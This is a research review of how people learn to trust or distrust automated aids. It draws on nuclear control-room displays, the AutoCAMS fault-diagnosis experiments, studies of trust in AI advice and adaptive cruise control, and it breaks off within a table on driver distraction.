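Practising with the display on and with it off still leaves out the case where it is on but wrong. Nine units had systems that showed inaccurate information. Some systems let anyone at a connected terminal replace a live reading with a typed value, and nothing on the screen revealed the change. A crew that has practised losing the display has learned to work from the other instruments, but not necessarily to recognise when it should turn to them.

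An experiment from the same period raised the possibility that the display could make a crew's work harder even when its information was correct. Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, tested 20 current or former operators of an experimental reactor in Idaho, who averaged about nine years' experience operating reactors. All controlled a simulated reactor from a touch screen. Four groups also had a safety display on a second screen, each in a different graphic format, and a fifth group had only the touch screen. Each operator faced six faults in random order, including a burst steam generator tube and a relief valve stuck open.

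Two examiners who licensed reactor operators classified every action. Operators earned three points for a desirable action in the expected sequence and lost three for a harmful action outside it. Those with only the control panel averaged about 94 points. Groups that also had a safety display averaged between 40 and 70, and about 50 overall. The difference was statistically significant.

This result is tentative because each group had only four people and scores varied widely within groups. The score was a sum, so operators could raise it by taking many helpful actions as well as by avoiding harmful ones. The examiners' overall percentage ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant. Only one of the many measurements of the plant's condition clearly favoured the panel-only group, whose reactor power strayed less from its limits after the relief valve stuck open.

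Blackman and Gilmore also cautioned that their control panel put all the necessary controls and readings on a single screen, so it already gave the kind of overview that a safety display was meant to provide. Real control rooms of the time had scattered instruments and no such overview, so the same display might have saved operators effort there.

They thought the most likely explanation was that operators had to divide their attention between two screens. If so, practice might help, and they cited research in which people got better at doing two tasks together by rehearsing them together. The operators in the experiment had learned to use the panel and their display in a single training programme, where they watched ten faults unfold on the display, and none had months of experience using the two together. The result therefore fits the idea that an aid operators have seldom practised with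 can be a burden in an emergency, but the experiment had no group of routine users, so it could not show whether regular use would remove that burden.

### Evidence from a crisis system in Sweden

Swedish officials' experience with WIS, a web-based crisis system, comes closer to testing Turoff's maxim. Public bodies use WIS to share logs and reports about a crisis. It launched in 2009 and later connected about 500 organisations and more than 7,000 users. WIS does not detect, diagnose or recommend anything, so it is not an automated decision aid in the sense used here, but the officials' experience shows whether people turn to an emergency tool they seldom use.

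For *Framing Crisis Information Systems* (2020), Saarikko, Nuldén and colleagues interviewed 16 civil servants at 10 of Sweden's 21 county boards, which coordinate crisis response in their regions. One of them said that WIS, a crisis information system, was not hard to use, but that people used it so seldom that the biggest obstacle was remembering how to log on. When a crisis broke suddenly, staff first alerted key people by telephone or through the emergency services, and only then decided whether to open a shared page in WIS. If they opened one, they usually did so within the first hour.

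Officials found the system much more useful in slow crises. They mentioned the arrival of large numbers of migrants in 2015, which lasted for months and involved many organisations. Like EMISARI, WIS could be valuable to people with little practice if they had time during the crisis to learn how to use it. The maxim would be more accurate if limited to emergencies in which the first minutes or hours matter.

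Even in sudden crises, lack of practice may not be the main reason staff used the telephone. A call gets an immediate answer and confirms that the right person has heard the news, whereas officials who posted in WIS could not be sure who would read it. An expert WIS user might therefore also have telephoned first. Saarikko and colleagues did not compare boards that used WIS daily with boards that rarely opened it, and they relied on what officials remembered and chose to report.

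They did identify a plausible problem with rare use, which is that someone who seldom opens the system has to make sense of the tool and the crisis at the same time. The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency, which runs WIS, encouraged organisations to use it for routine tasks such as keeping a logbook, much as Turoff had recommended. Saarikko and colleagues instead suggested more research on how people can use familiar everyday tools in a crisis. With either approach, people would use the same tools in emergencies as in normal work.

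### Choosing among aids in a digital control room

People may not use an aid even when it is available every day. A new nuclear unit with a fully digital control room began supplying electricity in Finland in spring 2023. That December, Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues surveyed its operators for *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* (2024), and 26 of the 30 replied. The operators could use either paper or electronic procedures and preferred paper, although the electronic ones guide them through a task and can include live plant data.

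The operators preferred the paper procedures partly because they were familiar with them from simulator training. They also found paper easier to annotate and navigate during long, complicated tasks. The electronic procedures sometimes failed to open or scroll, and they took up a screen that operators wanted for plant information. Koskinen and colleagues had expected more support for the electronic version, because earlier research had found that people took fewer wrong actions with computer-based procedures than with paper.

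The same operators actively used three large screens that gave an overview of the main plant readings and served a similar purpose to the safety display of the 1980s. They said the screens helped them build and maintain situation awareness in different operating situations. Most also thought they could follow what their colleagues were doing, although researchers had feared that digital control rooms would make this harder.

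The survey focused on normal operation and recorded opinions, so it did not measure how well the crew would use either aid in an emergency. After several months with both aids available on every shift, the operators had regular practice with the overview screens but probably much less with the electronic procedures.

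## What do people learn from an aid that is nearly always right?

People who use a good aid every day mostly see it get things right. Researchers have studied what this teaches them by giving people a reliable aid for a few hours and then making it fail. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system from the first section.

For most of a session, five subsystems keep the capsule's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges without help. Then the oxygen or nitrogen supply develops one of nine possible faults, such as a leaking valve, a blocked valve or a broken sensor. The alarm lights up and the aid names a fault.

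Each fault has its own symptoms. If the aid names a fault that leaves the nitrogen flow normal, the student can check by clicking on the flow reading. For the hardest faults, the student also has to adjust the system and watch how it responds. During the 60-second repair, the student controls the affected supply by hand, unless the aid does so. A student who follows a wrong diagnosis finds out about a minute later, when the alarm stays red after the repair, and then has to keep the capsule stable while looking for the real fault.

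### Eighteen correct diagnoses, then a wrong one

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students on the system for a day and tested their knowledge of its faults. On the second day, 42 students worked with one of the three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. The aid made no mistakes during practice, but the researchers told students it was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

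The session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. At the end of the fourth block, a seventh fault occurred, and the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis.

When the aid was right, students who had it ordered the correct repair first time nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for students without it. When it was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

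These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid had to be to do more good than harm. If the aid is right in a proportion p of cases, students with it are correct at a rate of about p + 0.57(1 − p), and students without it at about 0.91p + 0.93(1 − p). The two rates are equal when p is about 0.8. The estimate rests on a single wrong diagnosis and treats all errors as equally harmful. It is not far from the 70 per cent that Wickens and Dixon reached in a 2007 meta-analysis. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites that figure as the reliability below which an aid may make performance worse.

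The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had continued to check the aid. Across the three blocks with the aid, students opened about 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses, and that share did not decline significantly. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They also checked hard faults less thoroughly than easy ones, and students with the most automated version often skipped the adjustments that the hardest faults required. Most of the checking that students dropped was not essential, so the learned carelessness that theory predicts hardly appeared in these two hours.

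Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent their usual time. In the earlier blocks, when the aid was correct, the two groups had spent equally long on the readings, so a supervisor could not have used viewing time to tell who would later be misled.

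In the last block, the students diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Students whose aid had left them to keep the capsule stable manually kept oxygen within its range much better than they had at the start, but students whose aid had done this for them got slightly worse. This second group had kept practising diagnosis, at least by checking, but had not practised control.

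Shorter spells of automation may do no such harm. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 young adults do three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, and then by hand again. After four rounds, they found no significant loss of manual performance. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens to a skill that someone stops using for years. Manzey and colleagues thought their results might understate the loss in real work.

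### One failure at the start

The second AutoCAMS experiment separated the effect of seeing a failure from the effect of seeing many successes. Manzey and colleagues randomly divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22, all using the most automated version of the aid. In two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. One of these groups then received five correct diagnoses and the other received 20. The remaining two groups received either five or 20 correct diagnoses without the early failure. All four groups received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The researchers had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

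The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Total | 6 of 44 (14%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. The difference between 9 and 2 errors is statistically significant, but would not have been with one more error among the students who had seen a failure. Other evidence supports this finding, including an earlier AutoCAMS study by Bahner and colleagues in which the aid failed during training. In the two longer groups, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0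 per cent for the others, and this gap lasted for all four blocks.

The number of correct diagnoses had no measurable effect on errors. Students who had seen no failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This is the opposite of what the feedback-loop model predicts, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Over all 88 students, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the longer run extends from about 16 percentage points fewer errors to about 12 points more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate harmful effect.

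Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours are also a poor substitute for the 1,000 an operator might receive in a year. If caution declines over months, this experiment was too short to detect it. The experiment did not test how long the benefit of seeing a failure lasts either. The students who benefited had seen one that day, whereas an experienced operator may have last seen one years ago.

Error rates varied considerably between experiments. With the same version of the aid, 5 of 14 students in the first experiment followed its first wrong diagnosis, which came after 18 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so in the second, after 20 correct ones. In earlier studies with nearly the same task, the proportion ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. These experiments are therefore better evidence that experiencing the aid's failures helps than of how often trained operators would be misled.

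### Looking but not seeing

Manzey and colleagues wanted to find out why students followed the last diagnosis, so they stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Endsley uses similar freezes to measure situation awareness, but Manzey and colleagues also had a record of every click.

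Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who overruled the aid, only four failed to recall the readings correctly.

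Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They compare it with inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something but fail to notice it because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode.

A record of clicks or eye movements can therefore overstate an operator's situation awareness. The four students had looked in the right places but apparently had not noticed the low flow. Noticing it was level 1 of situation awareness, and without that they could hardly reach level 2, understanding that the aid had named the wrong fault. Requiring operators to open the readings before accepting a diagnosis might have helped the six who skipped some, but not these four.

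Faulty memory could also explain these answers, because the questions came after the decision. A student might have noticed the low flow, accepted the diagnosis and then remembered the flow that the diagnosis implied. The viewing times in the first experiment make this less likely, because students who were misled did not pause over the contradictory readings. But the direct evidence for looking without seeing comes from only four people, and we can't tell from it how common the problem is among professionals.

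### An aid that keeps missing problems

The AutoCAMS aid always reported that something was wrong, even when it named the wrong fault. Parasuraman and colleagues studied an aid that sometimes failed to report a problem. In a second experiment in their 1992 report, they asked 24 adults to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a pointer drifted from its normal position. Usually the system detected the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the problem. When it missed a drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the drift and press a key.

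For half the participants, the system caught the same number of the 16 problems in every block, either 14 (87.5 per cent) or nine (about 56 per cent). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves did about equally well in the first block, but from the second onwards, people whose system varied caught significantly more of the problems it missed. They were soon catching over 80 per cent of them, while detection stayed low among people whose system was constant.

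The researchers then switched the system off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used a system with constant reliability improved, but still caught fewer problems than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an impression of a system early and stop questioning it if nothing seems to change.

People whose system missed seven problems in every block monitored it no better than people whose system missed two. The groups were small, so the comparison could have failed to detect a real difference. Still, a single failure made students in AutoCAMS more careful, while dozens of failures had little apparent effect here.

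One likely reason is that the failures in this task were easy to overlook. If neither the system nor the participant detected a drifting pointer, it corrected itself after ten seconds and left no sign on the screen. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a student who followed a wrong diagnosis had to deal with a red alarm. An aid can therefore fail many times without the operator gaining any experience of failure.

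*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. The harm from constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the problems the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied. So the effect depended on the other tasks, as we would expect if people neglect an automated system to attend to work they must do by hand.

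Variation does not always help people judge an aid. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), people sorted shapes with help from several aids. An aid's reliability affected their performance more when each aid had its own session than when the aids appeared in random order. Changes every ten minutes may keep people alert, while changes on every trial make it hard to learn which aid to trust. The aids in both tasks were wrong far more often than one time in 100, so neither task directly tests an aid that is nearly always right.

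### How trust changes after a success or failure

In the two longer AutoCAMS groups, students repeatedly rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 10. Those who saw no early failure began with fairly high trust, which rose over the first three blocks. Their trust fell to slightly below its starting level after the aid's only wrong diagnosis. Students who saw the aid fail at the outset lost trust sharply, and five correct diagnoses did not restore it. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

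John Lee and Neville Moray had found a similar pattern in a 1992 study in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Trust in an automatic pump rose slowly while it worked and fell steeply when it failed. Yang and colleagues tested whether the same happens when failures are common. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then asked them in 40 trials which of two pictures they had seen before. Each person chose, received advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and then made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid. Failures again changed trust more than successes did.

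A careful learner would show this imbalance too, so it need not be irrational. Under the rule of succession from the second section, someone who has seen 48 correct diagnoses and no failures estimates the failure rate at 1/50, or 2 per cent. Another success lowers the estimate to 1/51, a change of about 0.04 percentage points. A failure instead raises it to 2/51, a change of about 1.9 points, or 49 times as much. The success carries little information because the person already expected it.

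Recent data on people's beliefs fit this account. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, analysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases, their estimate did not change. The more the result differed from what they had expected, the more likely they were to change their estimate. People may still have learned something when their estimate stayed the same, since they may round their answers or not bother to move a slider.

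How people respond to a failure also depends on its consequences. In the picture experiment, Yang and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and that correct advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. An operator who catches a wrong diagnosis in time may therefore learn less from it than one who follows it, even though the aid was equally unreliable in both cases.

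Trust sometimes hardly responds to experience. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or blue, with help from an aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, yet their trust did not follow the change. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even when it had become no better than chance.

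The results of the two experiments may differ partly because Yang and colleagues asked about trust after every trial, just after participants had learned the result, while Holland and Neyedli asked after every tenth trial. A person may react to the latest failure without changing their general opinion of the aid. If so, operators whose aid slowly gets worse could keep the opinion they formed when it was good.

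Trust does not reliably predict what people do. In AutoCAMS, students who saw an early failure gradually regained trust but kept checking thoroughly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found nearly the reverse among 40 people in a driving simulator. When the automated car swerved out of its lane, drivers trusted it less and watched the road more. Once it drove normally again, their extra watching faded quickly, but their trust took longer to recover. Trust fell just as much whether the car swerved early or late in the drive.

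The drivers could see when the swerving stopped, and they had videos to watch, so they had reason to return to their old habits. The AutoCAMS students could not tell by looking at the aid whether its next diagnosis would be right. Failures that people can see may therefore affect checking for less time than failures they can discover only by checking, though nobody has compared the two directly. Without failures, trust seems to settle early. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, it rose slightly over the first few drives and then levelled off.

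In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) also found that people who said they trusted an aid more were only slightly more likely to follow it. Their participants steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended the right direction 87.5 per cent of the time. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant relationship between trust and behaviour across people.

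Comparing people by how they respond to errors can also mislead. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their own judgement after 10.7 per cent of the AI's recommendations when it had just made what looked to them like an obvious mistake, compared with 22.0 per cent otherwise. The gap almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between people, rounds and recommendations. Some people may rarely have changed their judgement, whatever the AI had just done. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the AutoCAMS result is more convincing than a survey of operators who happen to have seen failures.

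Even with random assignment, errors do not always put people off an aid entirely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three errors, and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce the bids more than errors on hard ones.

### What people learn when nobody corrects them

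Many users of AI advice never find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with advice from the language model GPT-4.5. Some students discussed each question with the model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only one line stating its recommended answer.

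On the first four questions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Half the students found out the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the model always recommended a wrong answer. The table shows how often students who talked with the model switched to its answer.

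| The model's first four answers | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row gave students no clear protection against being misled, since the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. With feedback, seeing the model fail made students much harder to mislead, which agrees with the AutoCAMS result.

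The top row suggests that seeing the model succeed can also do harm. Students who knew that the model had been right four times gave up a correct answer more often than students who had received the same good advice without confirmation. Jones and colleagues emphasise that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors, but these figures suggest that confirmed successes can also raise trust. Feedback may also have made students doubt themselves, because they learned that some of their own most confident answers had been wrong.

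When students saw only the one-line recommendation, which is closer to the diagnosis in AutoCAMS, far fewer followed it when it was wrong. With feedback, 25 per cent did so after four right answers and 6 per cent after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. A persuasive explanation can therefore make a wrong recommendation more dangerous, even for people who know the correct answer.

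Seeing the model fail helped people less when they were unsure of the answer themselves. In the first experiment, 123 students had little confidence about the last question. Feedback had shown them that the model was wrong four times in a row, but 61 per cent still accepted its next answer.

These conversations lasted only a few minutes, so they cannot show what happens after months of use. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events with AI advice, and those who used generative AI more often outside the study relied more on that advice. Regular use may have made them more reliant, but people inclined to rely on AI may also choose to use it more often.

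*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that a more accurate assistant can teach learners less when they can copy its answers, because they have less reason to check them. The theory covers training in which a correct explanation follows every answer, so it leaves open whether people's judgement declines when they use an assistant every day without noticing its errors.

### When an update makes experience out of date

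Even an operator's accurate mental model of an aid can become wrong if the aid changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it in the cases it gets wrong.

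Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers inspected 150 objects for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Players could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer worked out for them, for no net gain or loss. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Players could expect to make money only by learning which kinds of object Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

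Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent for some players. When the new version made errors only where the old one had, such as on small blue squares, scores improved. When it made new kinds of errors, players did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

After an aid is updated, a player who relies on knowledge of its old weaknesses can do worse than one who knows nothing about it. Before the update, a player who knows Marvin's weaknesses accepts its advice only on the 80 per cent of objects where it is right, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version gets all the old problem cases right but is wrong on a different 15 per cent of objects. A player who keeps to the old strategy now accepts correct advice on 65 per cent of objects and wrong advice on 15 per cent, and earns an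 average of only 0.2 cents. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn 1 cent, still far less than a player who had learned the new weaknesses.

Updates of this kind may not be rare. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. The new version of one program, which predicted deaths in hospital, was more accurate overall but correct on only 40 per cent of the cases the old version had got right. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during retraining. The researchers found that avoiding some new errors often lowered accuracy only slightly, but avoiding nearly all of them lowered it more.

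An update to the aid affects routine and crisis-only users differently. Routine users have more habits to unlearn, but players in the game who received feedback eventually adapted, and their scores settled again. Routine users can adjust on ordinary days if the new errors appear in ordinary cases and someone notices them. An operator who trained on the old version and next uses the aid in an emergency may have the same outdated mental model and no chance to correct it first.

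## Do drivers who know their assistance system react better in danger?

Participants in the laboratory experiments worked with an aid for a few hours, but many drivers have used the same assistance system for years. Researchers can compare these drivers directly with newcomers by exposing both groups to the same sudden hazard in a simulator, which few other fields allow.

Most of these comparisons involve adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it when radar detects a vehicle too close ahead. The driver still steers and remains responsible for everything the car does.

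Results from driving apply only partly to decision aids, because a driver assistance system acts on the car as well as informing the driver. The system stays in control if the driver does nothing, whereas a decision aid's advice takes effect only when the operator follows it. Drivers can also see the road and feel the car speed up, but control-room operators see the plant mainly through its instruments.

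### When another car cuts in

Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014), in *Learning from experience*, tested 31 drivers in a simulator, of whom 21 already used adaptive cruise control and ten were new to it. The experienced users had driven with the system for 1.6 years on average, for about 18,000 kilometres a year. Before the test, everyone learned about the system's limits and practised using it, so even the newcomers had some experience with it. The experiment is also part of Larsson's doctoral thesis, *Automation and the nature of driving* (2013).

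In slow traffic, a car in the left lane signalled and suddenly cut in front of the participant. A person can recognise this manoeuvre before the other car crosses the lane marking, but adaptive cruise control takes about two seconds longer. In the simulator, the system lost track of the car it had been following and briefly accelerated when it should have slowed down.

The researchers measured the time from the other car's signal until the participant braked. Both groups took about two seconds longer to brake with the system on than when driving manually, but the delay was significantly smaller for experienced users. The two groups did not differ in manual driving. Adding automatic steering made no difference to either group.

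Larsson thought experienced users might have learned to react to the unexpected acceleration itself. In a separate questionnaire, owners of the system said they noticed from the feel of the car when the radar had lost the vehicle ahead. A control-room display gives no such physical cue when its diagnosis is wrong, so operators may not gain this benefit from regular use.

Experienced users who stepped in did so sooner than newcomers who stepped in, but the experiment does not show that they would have avoided more crashes. No collision was possible, because the system would have braked at the last moment if the driver had not, so braking sooner was not necessarily a better decision. The analysis also left out drivers who did not slow down at all.

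In another simulator situation, the same drivers saw the car ahead leave the main road at an exit. Adaptive cruise control can handle this by accelerating and then following the next car. Several newcomers switched the system off with the button, but none of the experienced users did. Experience seems to have taught them when they could leave the system alone, which is useful when an aid is right.

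In a sharp bend, the adaptive cruise control's radar lost the car ahead and the system accelerated. Only experienced users crossed the lane markings with the system on, possibly because they left it on for too long. But there were twice as many experienced users as newcomers, so a few crossings are weak evidence that experience was harmful. Experienced users also trusted the system more, although trust did not predict what drivers did.

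### Faster on the road, slower in the simulator

Larsson found that, on real roads, drivers using adaptive cruise control braked sooner than those driving without it when the car cutting in had signalled. This is the opposite of the delay seen in the simulator. The data came from a European field trial in which Volvo recorded months of everyday driving, with adaptive cruise control available in some periods and not in others. Larsson identified 674 moments in these recordings when a car cut in and the driver braked.

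The most likely explanation is that drivers in the field trial chose when to use the system, while in the simulator the researchers decided. Drivers in the field trial may have switched it on in conditions they found easy and kept it off in traffic where a car was likely to cut in. Pressing the brake also turns adaptive cruise control off, so some drivers on the road may have braked early to take back control, even if they had no urgent need to slow down.

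Other differences could have contributed. The cars had a collision warning only during the months with adaptive cruise control, and the simulator had none. The field analysis also included only drivers who braked, so drivers who waited for the system to react and never touched the pedal did not count as slow.

The field data therefore do not establish that adaptive cruise control makes people react faster, but they suggest that a delay measured in a simulator may overstate the danger when people can choose suitable conditions for using a system. Operators cannot choose the conditions of an emergency, so simulator delays may better reflect the danger they face.

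### When the system fails to handle a stationary car

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested drivers in a more dangerous situation. They compared 26 people, some of whom used the system in their own driving and some of whom did not. Each drove twice in a simulator, once with adaptive cruise control and once manually. On both drives, they came upon a stationary vehicle in their motorway lane, which the system failed to handle when it was on.

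The risk of collision was higher with the system than without it, for experienced users as well as non-users. The safety margin that users kept correlated strongly with their mental model of how the system would behave in this situation. Their trust in the system had no detectable effect.

After the failure, drivers had a more accurate mental model of the system, but their trust in it had not changed. In the AutoCAMS experiments, by contrast, one failure lowered trust sharply. A driver can reasonably learn that the system doesn't handle stationary cars and still trust it to follow moving ones, so a general question about trust may not measure what the driver has learned.

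In both simulator studies, experienced users and newcomers did worse with the system on than when driving manually. Larsson and colleagues also found that experience reduced the delay in reacting. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found no benefit of experience, but they measured collision risk and safety margins in a different event, and they tested so few drivers that they could have missed a moderate benefit.

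Drivers also meet some of these events more often than others. Cars cut in often, and Larsson cites an estimate by the engineer Hermann Winner that adaptive cruise control picks the wrong vehicle to follow about once an hour. Someone who drives 18,000 kilometres a year with the system, at an average of 90 kilometres an hour, uses it for 200 hours and would see about 200 such mistakes that year. Winner suggested that these mistakes might be useful because they accustom drivers to taking back control.

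A stationary vehicle in a motorway lane is much rarer. A driver could have seen hundreds of the system's ordinary mistakes without encountering this one. Experiencing failures may therefore help drivers mainly with the kinds they have already seen, although a study would have to test both events on the same drivers to establish this.

### Owners differ from other drivers

Neither study randomly assigned people to years of using the system. Experienced users had chosen to buy or drive a car with it, so they may have differed from newcomers from the start. In Larsson's simulator experiment, the experienced users were on average 55 years old and had held a driving licence for 36 years, while the newcomers were 38 and had held one for 19.

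Larsson pointed out that older drivers usually react more slowly, so the benefit of experience with the system might be larger than it appeared. But the experienced users had also been driving for nearly twice as long as the newcomers, which could have made them better at anticipating hazards. The researchers did recruit newcomers who drove a lot, and the two groups covered similar distances each year.

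Comparing each group with its own manual driving helps to separate these explanations. Suppose owners brake after 2 seconds when driving manually and after 3.5 seconds with the system on, while newcomers take 2.5 and 5 seconds. The system adds 1.5 seconds for owners and 2.5 for newcomers, so owners have a one-second advantage that applies only with the system on, separate from their half-second advantage in manual driving.

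This method cannot remove differences that appear only when people use automation. Nine of the owners who returned Larsson's questionnaire never used adaptive cruise control, several because it did not suit their way of driving. If people who handle the system badly tend to give it up, the remaining users will outperform newcomers even if they have learned nothing from using it. The bias could also run the other way if the system appeals to people who want to pay less attention to the road.

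### What drivers learn, and what they forget

Studies that follow new users over time avoid comparing them with people who chose to own the system. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months.

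Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. If a task takes 10 seconds on the first drive and each doubling of the number of drives cuts that time by a fifth, the task takes 8 seconds on the second drive, 6.4 on the fourth and about 5.1 on the eighth. The time falls by 2 seconds between the first and second drives, but by only 1.3 seconds between the fourth and eighth.

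In the experiment, learning levelled off after the fifth drive, by which point people had driven 185 kilometres over about 3.5 hours. Someone who uses the system every day could reach that point within a week. If the same is true of other aids, years of routine use may add little to an operator's basic fluency, and someone who uses the aid only in a crisis could gain most of that fluency in a few sessions.

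Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tended to forget system limits they had read about in the manual but did not meet on the road. A person who has used a system for years may therefore know less about a rare failure than a newcomer who read the manual yesterday. The researchers recommended reminding drivers of the limits from time to time.

The answers to Larsson's questionnaire seem at first to contradict this, because the longer people had owned a car with the system, the more likely they were to name at least one limit. Long-term owners mentioned sharp bends less often than newer owners did, but gave more specific examples, such as poor performance in snow. Drivers can meet these limits on ordinary journeys, so owners could learn about them from use while forgetting others.

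The questionnaire compared different owners rather than following the same people over time, so it cannot show whether anyone learned or forgot. Long-term owners may also have left out sharp bends because the problem seemed too obvious to mention. Still, both studies fit the idea that drivers learn the limits they meet in daily use and forget the others. They are likely to forget that the system may not react to a stationary car on a motorway.

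### Attention after a month of partial automation

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to such systems.

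Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist and recorded them on camera (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, perhaps because they still had to steer.

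*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent eating, grooming, using a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
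|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

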